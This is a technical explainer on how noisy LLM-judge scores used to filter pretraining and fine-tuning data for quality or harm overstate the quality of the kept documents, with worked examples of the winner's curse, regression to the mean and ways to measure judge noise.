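# Filtering training documents by noisy LLM judge scores: the winner's curse and regression to the mean

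## How LLM judges score and filter training documents

A large language model (LLM) learns to write by predicting text in a very large collection of documents, which its developers have to select. Many developers now leave much of this selection to another LLM, called the judge. The judge scores each document for educational value, harmfulness or some other criterion, and the developers keep the documents on the right side of a chosen threshold. The scores contain errors, and a document is more likely to pass if the error is in its favor, so the documents that pass are on average worse than their scores indicate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It follows from regression to the mean, the tendency of things picked for an extreme measurement to look less extreme when measured again.

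Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. In fine-tuning, it trains further on far fewer examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, which turn it into an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a pretraining corpus of about 500 million documents for a fairly small model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) searched for harmful examples in Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection of just under a million examples.

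Developers filter training documents because a training run has a fixed budget of tokens, and the choice of documents affects both the model's accuracy and the cost of reaching it (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*). They also filter for safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained without text about AI showed misaligned behaviour less often than models trained on the full data.

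### The usual pipeline

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. Xu and colleagues list typical rules, which keep a page only if it has between 50 and 100,000 words and drop it if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates or if it contains any word on a blocklist. Such rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they check only surface features of the text. For example, a blocklist cannot distinguish a page that encourages self-harm from one that helps people recover from it.

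A language model can make that distinction. The developers first write a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. They put the rubric and a document into a prompt, and the model, acting as judge, returns a score, often with a short reason. Running a large model over every page of a web corpus would cost too much, so the judge scores only a sample. The developers then use those scores to train a distilled classifier, a small model that learns to reproduce them, and run it over the whole corpus. Finally, they choose a cut, the minimum score a document needs to be kept.

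Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, built and evaluated a pipeline of this kind for 35 European languages. They took their 0 to 5 scale of educational value from FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus of web pages filtered in a similar way. Trained human readers scored 511 pages, with three readers per page. Twelve candidate judges then scored the same pages, and the best of them reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Three of the strongest judges then labeled up to 500,000 pages per language, and the researchers trained small classifiers on those labels. The classifiers agreed with the human readers slightly better than the judges had. They also processed about 11,000 documents a minute on a single graphics processor, or roughly 500 million a month.

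### Safety Pretraining, a filter for harm

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same steps to an alignment criterion, how unsafe a document is for a general audience. Its scale also runs from 0 to 5, but a higher score means the document is less safe.

| Score | Level | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Suitable for everyone, including children |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, passing references to alcohol |
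| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults, mild medical or financial advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Strong slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed advice that could cause harm |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, private data |

The judge is prompted to assign the highest level that applies rather than add up points, so one passage can determine the score of a long document. The prompt also rates different kinds of content on a single scale, so a page of reckless investment tips and a page of extremist propaganda can both get a 4.

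GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a subset of FineWeb, the large open web corpus that FineWeb-Edu comes from. The team held out some of these labels, compared other scorers against them, and chose two of those scorers to use at scale.

One was a distilled classifier, made up of an embedding model with 137 million parameters, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer that predicts one of the six scores. Most web pages are harmless, so a classifier can look accurate by predicting 0 nearly every time. The team therefore added toxic text from sources such as the forum 4chan to the training examples and gave extra weight to documents with scores above 0. The embedding model reads at most 512 tokens, so the team split longer documents into chunks and took the highest score of any chunk. Each extra chunk is another chance for a false alarm, so long documents will tend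 to look more harmful than they are, even if the classifier is no worse on long texts than on short ones.

The other scorer was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with roughly 7 billion parameters, which used the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini. Maini and colleagues had also tried models from Meta's Llama family, but these often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. One such page described a student's home-made robotic sunglasses and opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. Llama 3.1-8B scored it 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

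Each document's final score was the higher of the two scorers' scores, with the aim of improving recall, the share of truly unsafe documents that the filter catches. With a cutoff of 1, the classifier alone caught 77% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini had marked unsafe, Qwen alone caught 89%, and the two together caught 95%. With a cutoff of 3, the figures were 68%, 52% and 75%. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they do not reveal its errors.

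Taking the higher of two scores also tends to select the larger error. If two scorers are each right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the higher score will exceed the truth by 0.56 points on average. The comparison in *Safety Pretraining* shows a similar problem. The combined score labelled as harmful more documents that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0, and it matched the six-level labels less well than the classifier did alone. Taking the higher score is still reasonable for a team that would much rather lose a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

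Maini and colleagues used the scores to choose which documents to rewrite, as well as which to keep or remove. They compared these uses by training 1.7-billion-parameter models and measuring how often each complied with harmful requests after some further fine-tuning on mathematics. A model trained only on documents that scored 0 complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for one trained on the raw data. Adding rewritten versions of the documents that scored 1 to 3, with their dangers explained, lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding refusals and moral lessons made from the worst documents lowered it to 20.0%. The team's explanation is that a model never exposed to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That seems plausible, but a filter this strict also removes a good deal of harmless text, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

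### Keeping the best and removing the worst

FineWeb-Edu keeps documents with high educational scores, while a harm filter removes documents with high harm scores. The same statistics apply to both, because negating the harm score turns it into a quality score on which the filter removes the lowest-scoring documents. Both filters select documents for their extreme scores, and those scores are, on average, more extreme than the true values. The pages an educational filter keeps are therefore less educational on average than their scores suggest, and the pages a harm filter removes are less harmful.

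The second case can be severe. Minder and colleagues scored their own corpus with a classifier from the *Safety Pretraining* project, then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore some of the documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had given a harm score of 5, Claude gave 2.7% a 5 and 61% a 0 or 1.

Errors have different effects in harm filters and quality filters. A harm filter's false alarms remove harmless text from the training data. The harmful documents it misses stay in, but the kept set is so large that a few thousand of them hardly change the average. When a quality filter keeps only a small top slice, the low-quality documents it wrongly accepts make up a noticeable share of what the model learns from.

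### A model of the error

To predict these effects one needs a simple description of how a score goes wrong. The one in use from here on is

S = Q + stable judge bias + run-to-run noise.

S is the score that the judge or classifier reports. Q is true quality, the score the document would get if the intended criterion were applied without error. Because Q depends on the criterion, a document can deserve a high score and still be bad for the model, and correcting the judge's errors would not fix this. Reddy and colleagues found that the fine-tuning examples that weaken a model's safety often look harmless, and that ranking examples by the change each would make to the model's parameters identified them better than an LLM judge did.

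Stable judge bias is the part of the error that a judge repeats every time it scores the same document. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Stable bias is harmful mainly when it differs between documents, as this one does between pages that already read like an encyclopedia and pages that do not. A bias that raised every score equally would do little damage, because the ranking would not change and developers could move the cutoff.

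Run-to-run noise is the part of a score that changes when the same judge scores the same document again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between a judge's repeated scores on the same question made up 44.7% of the total variation. The answers were all good, so they varied little in quality, and noise made up a larger share of the variation than it would in a mixed pool of web pages. The other 55.3% includes stable bias as well as true quality, and repeated scoring cannot separate the two. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues more generally that data from one judge under one prompt cannot isolate the judge's own errors, and that isolating them requires either trusted reference labels or varied prompts.

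A classifier distilled from an LLM judge has practically no run-to-run noise, because its fixed weights give the same text the same score each time. It still makes errors, but they are all stable biases, including any it learned from random errors in the judge's labels.

### The running example

We can quantify this with a few standard terms. The mean is the average, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical value lies from the mean. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The normal curve is bell-shaped, with about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Its top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

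In the running example, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total error, which combines stable bias and run-to-run noise, has the same distribution and is independent of true quality. Their variances therefore add, giving the scores a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The developers keep the top tenth by score, so the cutoff is 1.28 × 1.41, or 1.81. A document with a true quality of 1.0 is a little short of the true top tenth, but if its formal tone adds 0.5 to its score and run-to-run noise adds 0.4, it scores 1.9 and is kept. A better document, with a true quality of 2.0 and an error of −0.5, scores 1.5 and is rejected.

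Half the variance in these scores is error, which implies a correlation of 0.71 between score and true quality. That is close to what the best judges achieved against human readers in the tests by Ali and colleagues. If anything, those tests overstate how well the judges would do on an ordinary crawl, because the test set had roughly equal numbers of pages at most score levels. Most pages in an ordinary crawl sit near the bottom of the scale, so their true differences are smaller and the same errors matter more. The example also assumes a normal curve, but real scores are often whole numbers with a floor and a ceiling, and a harmless page with a true harm score of 0 can only be scored too high. The example gives the direction and rough size of each effect, but a particular filter needs its own measurements.

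The kept documents' scores overstate their quality, by a factor of two in the running example. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to systems that try out changes to themselves and adopt whichever measured best, where the measured gain exceeds the true gain on average. The selection is also unstable. Scoring the documents again, or using another equally accurate judge, would change the outcome for many documents near the cutoff. Because part of the error is stable, the corpus favours whatever the judge overrates, and scoring more documents does not correct this. The kept set also loses variety, because documents that score highly on one rubric tend to resemble one another and the filter selects each by its own score, regardless of how many similar documents it has already kept.

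## Measuring the noise in the scores

Before choosing a cutoff, developers need to know how much of the variation in the scores is error. The most useful single figure is the shrinkage factor, the expected rise in true quality for each extra point of score. It would be 1 if the scores had no error. In the running example, half the variance in the scores is error, so the factor is 0.5, and a document that scores two points above the mean is expected to be only one point above the mean in true quality.

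Estimating the noise in the scores takes three steps: scoring the same documents again, changing the prompt and the judge, and comparing the scores with careful labels. Rescoring is easy and needs no labels, but on its own it detects only run-to-run noise and can make a poor judge look good.

### Step 1: score the same documents again

The team draws a random sample from the pool and has the judge score each document two or three times, with the prompt and settings it will use on the full corpus. For each document it computes the variance of the repeated scores (dividing by the number of runs minus one), then averages these variances over the sample. The result is the within-document variance, an estimate of the variance of the run-to-run noise. Repeat reliability, the correlation to expect between two scorings of the same documents, is then

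repeat reliability = 1 − (within-document variance ÷ total variance),

where the total variance is that of single scores across the sample. A document with scores of 2, 3 and 2 contributes a variance of 0.33, and one with three identical scores contributes 0. If half the error in the running example is run-to-run noise, the within-document variance is 0.5, the total variance is 2 and the repeat reliability is 0.75.

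Extra budget should go to scoring more documents rather than scoring each document more times. With 500 documents scored twice and a true reliability of 0.75, the estimated reliability will be within about 0.04 of the true value 95% of the time.

The sample has to resemble the pool, because the ratio depends on how much the documents differ. Suppose a team tested the same judge on pages from a single encyclopedia, where true quality had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. The judge's errors would be no larger, but its repeat reliability would drop from 0.75 to 0.6. Zhu found the same effect in a simulation of a related coefficient, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were, with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%. A report on a judge should therefore give the within-document variance as well as the ratio.

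Published measurements of repeat noise vary widely, and most come from judges of model outputs, such as chatbot answers and summaries, rather than web pages. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times under identical settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

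| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? (SummaC) | Which chatbot did better? (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most reliable of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Adding more runs, up to ten in early trials, did not change the estimates significantly. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency. Because the criterion made such a large difference, a team that changes its rubric has to measure the noise again.

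*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) is closer to document filtering because each judge scored one text at a time on a fixed scale. Twelve judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times per response. The steadiest judges gave their most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time, and the least steady 40 to 50%.

Newer judges can be more consistent. In *ListQA* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 list answers from each of three models five times, and all five grades matched for 86 to 90% of them. Each model's average grade moved by at most 0.0017 between runs. That stability is useful for comparing models, but it is little evidence of how reliable a filter would be, because a filter decides on each document separately and errors don't cancel as they do in an average.

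### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

In the running example, the error variance of 1 consists of 0.5 for stable bias and 0.5 for run-to-run noise. Two runs of the judge on the same document share the true quality and the stable bias, which together have a variance of 1.5. Dividing by the total variance of 2 gives the correlation of 0.75 between runs. But true quality accounts for only 1 of the 2 units of variance, so the shrinkage factor is 0.5. A developer who mistook 0.75 for the shrinkage factor would expect a document scoring 2 points above average to be 1.5 points better than average, when the correct estimate is 1 point.

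Removing randomness from the judge makes this worse. Setting the model to choose its most likely output every time brings repeat reliability close to 1, but the arbitrary part of the error remains as stable bias. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling, their judges' accuracy against human labels on SummaC was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below the averages for single runs with sampling on (59.1%, 69.8% and 79.4%).

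Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured the consistency and accuracy of LLM judges on the same texts. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, with each model scoring every answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave three identical scores for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama was less accurate despite being more consistent, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the people cannot explain the low correlations, since any two of them correlated at 0.97 on average. Both judges were weak by 2026 standards, however, so the gap between consistency and accuracy may be smaller for a strong judge.

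There is similar evidence for text written by people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English at least three times each. One or two scorings per essay were enough for a judge's scores to reach a reproducibility of 0.80, but the judges' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Human scores also contain errors, so the correlations with true quality were probably somewhat higher. Even so, averaging repeated scores made them more stable without making them as accurate as a human rater's.

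### Step 2: change the prompt and the judge

Without any labels, the team can score the same few hundred documents with two or three versions of the prompt and two or three judges, then compute the correlation between each pair of score sets. Rewording the prompt reveals errors that depend on the wording, and using a judge from another developer reveals errors peculiar to the original judge.

The stable bias in the running example has a variance of 0.5. Suppose 0.1 of this depends on the wording, 0.2 is specific to the judge model and 0.2 is common to all LLM judges. If the other judge's errors are equally large, the correlations are as follows.

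| Comparison | Variance in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same prompt | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Same judge, reworded prompt | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Different judge, reworded prompt | 1.2 | 0.60 |

Each change brings the correlation closer to the shrinkage factor of 0.5, but the correlation cannot reach it while the judges share a bias.

Rewording the prompt can matter more than this. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better and found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, although that test covered only ten questions. Over all 29 questions, the two judges agreed on 76%, which gives a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.51.

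*NormasTCU* (2026) provides a fuller comparison on a task closer to filtering, in which LLMs and people rated how relevant documents in Brazilian Portuguese were to search queries. Kappa was 0.82 to 0.91 between two prompts for the same model, 0.63 to 0.91 across all pairs of LLM raters, and 0.32 to 0.53 between an LLM and a person. Kappa between two people was 0.55 to 0.73, so disagreement among people does not fully explain their low agreement with the LLMs. The more likely explanation is that the models share biases or interpret the criterion differently from the people.

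Correlation also ignores uniform differences in harshness, so the team should compare average scores too. Sunkavalli's judges had similar correlations with human scores, yet their averages differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Moving to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by as much as 133 points. After such a shift, a filter with a fixed cutoff would keep a different share of the pool. If each version scored part of the corpus, the filter would favor documents scored by the more lenient one. Sunkavalli recommends fixing the model version and regularly rescoring a set of reference texts. A check with only 20 essays detected four of the five version changes in the study.

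### Step 3: compare the scores with careful labels

Detecting the bias that all the judges share requires an independent estimate of true quality. Usually, people read and label a random sample of documents, applying the rubric as its designers intended. The team then fits a straight line that predicts the label from the judge score. If labels and scores use the same scale, the slope estimates the shrinkage factor.

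The slope is a better figure to report than the correlation. Random errors in the labels lower the correlation, but they only make the slope less precise and do not bias it, provided they are unrelated to the judge's errors. If the labels in the running example had an error variance of 0.5, the correlation between scores and labels would drop from 0.71 to 0.58, while the slope would stay at 0.5. The correlation with the truth is also easy to misread next to repeat reliability, because it has to be squared before the two can be compared. A correlation of 0.71 looks almost as good as a reliability of 0.75, but its square is 0.5.

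With 300 such labels, the 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.42 to 0.58. With 100, it would run from about 0.36 to 0.64.

Minder and colleagues used the model Kimi K2.5 to judge short reflections that another model had written about pretraining documents, so their figures do not describe the scoring of the documents themselves. Their set of labels was small, with six of the researchers writing 120 reviews of 83 reflections. The team revised the judge's prompt about 50 times to match these reviews, and kappa for the decision to accept or reject a reflection rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa for the same prompt could differ by about 0.13 between runs, more than two thirds of the whole improvement, so picking the prompt with the highest kappa from 50 single runs would have been another case of the winner's curse. Because of this noise, the team tested one change at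 a time and ignored small movements in kappa.

Human labels need checking too. In a pilot, Ali and colleagues found that some readers misunderstood the educational rubric despite written guidelines, so they held a training session before the main study. Even after training, the three readers of a page differed by more than two points on a 0-to-5 scale for 14% of pages. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people labeled 1,150 web documents for education level, reasoning depth and two other attributes. Each person agreed more with two strong LLMs than with the other people. This would happen if the LLMs were close to the average human opinion and individual readers scattered around it. The result favors averaging several readers per document over trusting one, though the LLMs could still share a bias that the average reader lacks.

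Agreement is higher when the criteria are factual. *ES-Trace* (2026) used an LLM to score documentation for code-generating models from 0 to 5 on its disclosures about ethical sourcing. On 80 items, weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.87 between two people and 0.80 between the LLM and the people. The difference was not statistically significant. Whether a document discloses something is easier to verify than whether it is educational, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of criterion may not carry over to the other.

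A stronger model can supply labels more cheaply than people can, but it may repeat the judge's mistakes. If it shared the 0.2 of common bias in the running example, the estimated slope would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) tested small document annotators against Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents, and they warn that high agreement could hide errors that both make. A sensible compromise is to have the stronger model label a large sample and people label a random part of it.

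The choice of documents can also distort the comparison. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rescore 100 web pages that Llama 3.1 70B had scored for educational value, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The sample was spread evenly over the model's scores, whereas most web pages score low. If the pool averages about 1.2 and the shrinkage factor is 0.5, even a judge with no overall leniency would score such a sample about 0.65 points too high because of regression to the mean. That effect could therefore account for most of the 0.77-point gap. The sample was even less typical because it consisted of pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting.

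A purely random sample may contain very few documents near a high cutoff. The team can add more of them, as long as it weights the results back to the proportions in the pool. *ES-Trace* did this for its full set of 230 items, which it had selected partly by score, and found a weighted kappa of 0.83.

### Bunched scores and ties

Scores tend to pile up at one end of the scale. Judges of chatbot answers bunch them at the top. Girrbach and colleagues found that some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. Scores for web text usually pile up at the bottom. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), quality scores concentrated near zero with a flat upper tail. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) found that three common quality scores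 barely distinguished among low-quality documents. Harm scores are also concentrated at the bottom. In the corpus of Minder and colleagues, 77.4% of documents had a harm score of 0, and only 4.7% scored 3 or more.

When scores bunch at a few values, raw agreement can be high by chance alone. Two scorers who assigned scores at random, in the proportions that Minder and colleagues found, would give the same score to 62% of documents and put 91% on the same side of a cutoff of 3. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa and alpha account for this. A simpler check is to count how many of the documents that reach the cutoff in one run reach it again in the next.

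The average within-document variance can mislead for the same reason. If a judge scores thousands of obviously harmless pages 0 every time, those pages pull the average down, even if scores near the cutoff are erratic. The variance near the cutoff is the one that matters for the filter, so it is better to group documents by their score in the first run and compute the variance in each group from the later runs, which takes at least three runs in total.

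Ties limit the choice of cutoff. In the corpus of Minder and colleagues, a cutoff of 3 would remove 4.7% of documents and a cutoff of 2 would remove 12.9%. To remove a share in between, the team would need another way to choose among tied documents. A finer scale reduces ties. When Girrbach and colleagues compared pairs of answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers the same score 42.5% of the time on a 5-point scale and 27.1% of the time on a 10-point scale.

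### The error a distilled classifier adds

Repeat scoring can't measure a distilled classifier's errors, because they are the same on every run. The classifier learns some errors from the judge and adds others where it fails to reproduce the judge's scores. This may happen, for example, because it processes only the first part of a long page or because its training data included little text in a particular language.

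To measure the added error, the team compares the classifier with judge scores that it kept out of the training data. The judge's own noise limits how well the two can match. In the running example, a classifier that had perfectly learned the judge's average score for every document would correlate at only 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) with a single run of the judge, so a measured correlation of 0.80 would be a modest loss. A classifier with that correlation would also be closer to the truth than a single run of the judge, because training on many labels averages out much of the noise. This may partly explain why the classifiers of Ali and colleagues slightly outperformed their judges, although they credit the continuous scores and the quality of the embedding model.

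Larger classifiers tend to lose less. In tests by Idahl and colleagues, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an overall agreement of 0.729 with Gemini-3-Pro, and one with 4 billion had 0.779.

Comparing the classifier with a judge or a stronger model doesn't reveal a bias they share, so the team should also compare it directly with the careful labels. The team can reuse the labels it collected for the judge, but it has to fit a new line. The judge's shrinkage factor doesn't apply to the classifier, because the classifier makes different errors and its scores are often less spread out. In the audit by Minder and colleagues, a stronger model confirmed few of the highest harm scores, which shows how much error a classifier can have at the extreme that a filter acts on.

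### Genre, length and language

A single figure for the whole pool can hide large differences in noise between types of document, and those differences affect what the filter keeps. Suppose that textbooks and forum posts had the same distribution of true quality, with a variance of 1, but that the error variance was 0.5 for textbooks and 2 for forum posts. With a cutoff of 2, the filter would keep 12% of the forum posts and only 5% of the textbooks, purely because the forum posts' scores had larger errors. The forum posts it kept would have an average true quality of only 0.95, compared with 1.7 for the textbooks.

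Real judges do vary this much between subjects. Tiwari's Llama judge correlated with human scores at 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. The Qwen judge's correlations were 0.68 and 0.51 on those subjects, but 0.13 on writing. These figures are rough because each category had only 60 answers. Run-to-run noise also varies between questions. In Yagubyan's comparisons, about 30% of the questions got the same verdict in all 50 runs, while for 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of the runs disagreed with the majority. *Introspective X Training* (2026), which used an LLM to score pretraining documents from 1 to 5, cautions that scores may not mean the same thing in different domains.

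Short texts give a judge less information. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) had three LLMs label the features of short test examples. Pairs of judges agreed on 94% of the longer, more specific examples but only 30% of the shorter ones, most of which were one to three sentences long. This measure counted a single matching label as agreement, which may favor longer texts, but a stricter measure of overlap was also lower for the shorter examples (0.21, compared with 0.55).

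Ali and colleagues' classifiers performed well in most of their 35 languages but noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, which were rare in the embedding model's training data. How much a judge's scores change with the wording of its prompt may also depend on the language. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient hardly changed for Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for English essays (0.56). The two sets of essays also had different rubrics, so language may not be the cause.

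Measuring every combination of genre, length and language would take too many labels. With 50 labels in a group, the uncertainty in the slope is about ±0.2, too wide to tell a fairly good judge from a mediocre one. A team with a limited budget will learn more by labeling a few broad groups, chosen because they make up much of the pool or because the judge seems likely to be inaccurate on them. Repeat scoring needs no labels, so it can cover many more groups and help identify those that most need careful reading.

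## How far the kept documents' scores overstate their quality

The shrinkage factor converts one document's score into its expected quality. Developers usually care more about how much better the kept set as a whole is than the pool, and how much of the increase in average score reflects better quality. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, a short formula gives both amounts from the shrinkage factor, the spread of the scores and the kept fraction.

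### Deriving the formula

In the derivation, 0 stands for the pool mean, so a score of 2 means two points above the average document.

The first step concerns a single document. On average, its score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

shrinkage factor = variance of true quality ÷ variance of scores.

This is the slope of the best straight line for predicting quality from score. The slope equals the covariance of quality and score (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the score. Because the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality. When quality and error both follow normal curves, the average quality of documents with any given score lies exactly on the line.

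People often confuse predicting quality from a score with predicting a score from quality. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) illustrates the difference with 2,000 imaginary medical trials whose variances match those of the running example. Each trial is right on average, so a treatment of quality 2 gets an average result of 2. But a treatment with a result of 4 has an expected quality of only 2, because a result that high is usually due to luck as well as quality.

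The second step is to average over the kept documents. Each one's expected quality is the same multiple of its score, so the same holds for the averages:

mean true quality of kept documents = shrinkage factor × their mean score.

The last step is to find that mean score. Let p be the kept fraction and z the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) above which a fraction p of values lie. Those values have an average of φ(z)/p, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the curve at z. The result is this simple because the slope of the curve at any point x is −xφ(x). Adding up xφ(x) over everything above z therefore gives exactly φ(z), and dividing by p turns the total into an average. Putting the steps together:

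mean true quality = shrinkage factor × standard deviation of scores × φ(z)/p

overstatement = (1 − shrinkage factor) × standard deviation of scores × φ(z)/p.

### The running example

For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so φ(z)/p is 1.755. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the kept documents' mean score is 2.48. Their mean true quality is half that, or 1.24.

| Kept fraction | Cut | Mean score | Mean true quality | Mean true quality with a perfect judge | Kept documents that belong in the true top fraction |
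|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 10% | 1.81 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | 47% |
| 1% | 3.29 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | 27% |

At every kept fraction, the filter achieves 71% of the improvement a perfect judge would, which matches the 0.71 correlation between score and true quality. A team deciding whether to pay for a better judge can therefore use the correlation to see how much of the possible improvement its current judge already delivers. To report how good its corpus is, the team needs the square of the correlation, which is the shrinkage factor.

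When the filter keeps 10% of the pool, more than half of the kept documents are not in the top tenth by true quality. Most of these fall only slightly short. About 22% of the kept documents come from the next tenth of the pool, and only about 5% are worse than the average document.

The overstatement is also larger, on average, for kept documents of lower true quality, because they need a larger error to pass. A document with a true quality of 0.81 is one point below the cut, so it passes only if its error exceeds 1. This happens 16% of the time, and the score then exceeds the quality by 1.53 points on average. A document with a true quality of 2.81, one point above the cut, passes 84% of the time, and its score then exceeds its quality by 0.29 points on average.

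A noisier judge raises the average score of the kept documents while lowering their average true quality. If the error variance rose from 1 to 4, the shrinkage factor would fall to 0.2, and the top tenth would have a mean score of 3.92 but a mean true quality of 0.78. With an error variance of 0.25, the mean score would be 1.96 and the mean true quality 1.57. Comparing two judges by the average score of the documents they select can therefore make the worse judge look better.

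A team with real scores can use the kept documents' mean score instead of assuming that scores follow a normal curve. Suppose the pool averages 1.2 on a 0-to-5 scale, the kept documents average 3.4, and the slope from the labeled sample is 0.5. The kept documents score 2.2 points above the pool. Multiplying that gap by the slope gives 1.1, so their expected true quality is 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3. If the labels showed that the judge was 0.3 points too lenient across the pool, the estimate would drop to 2.0. This method assumes that the relationship between judge scores and true quality stays linear at the highest scores, where a random sample has the fewest labels to check it.

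### Regression to the mean, the winner's curse and related terms

Several fields have their own names for parts of this result. The names refer to different things, although they overlap and writers often use them interchangeably.

Regression to the mean appears when the kept documents are scored again. If the same judge rescored those in the running example, their mean would fall from 2.48 to 1.86, because the judge's repeat reliability is 0.75. A different judge with a reworded prompt, whose scores correlate at 0.60 with the original ones, would give a mean of 1.49. Error-free labels would give a mean of 1.24. If the original judge were a distilled classifier, which always gives a document the same score, rescoring would leave the mean at 2.48.

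The documents don't change between the two scorings. If the judge rescored the entire pool, the scores would be as spread out as before and the new top tenth would again average 2.48, but some of the documents in it would be different.

The winner's curse is the bias in the winner's reported figure. The term comes from auctions for offshore oil leases, where the company that most overestimated a field tended to win it and then earned less than it had expected. Language model leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines the curse as the expected difference between the top-ranked model's score and its true ability. The researchers studied a leaderboard of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two models were tied for first place at 79.2%, a score they estimated was 0.9 percentage points too high. The typical new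 record on that leaderboard in 2025 improved on the last by only 0.8 points. In a check across 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73.

On a leaderboard, adding tasks reduces the bias because it makes each model's score more precise. A filter can get the same benefit by scoring each document more times independently. Scoring a larger pool does not reduce the bias, because the errors of the kept documents are positive on average and do not cancel. At the bottom of a ranking, the bias is reversed, so rejected documents are somewhat better than their scores indicate. In the running example, the rejected 90% have an average score of −0.28 but an average true quality of −0.14.

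Decision analysts call the same bias the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if someone always chooses the option with the highest estimated value, the chosen options will on average be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. With four options the average error is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

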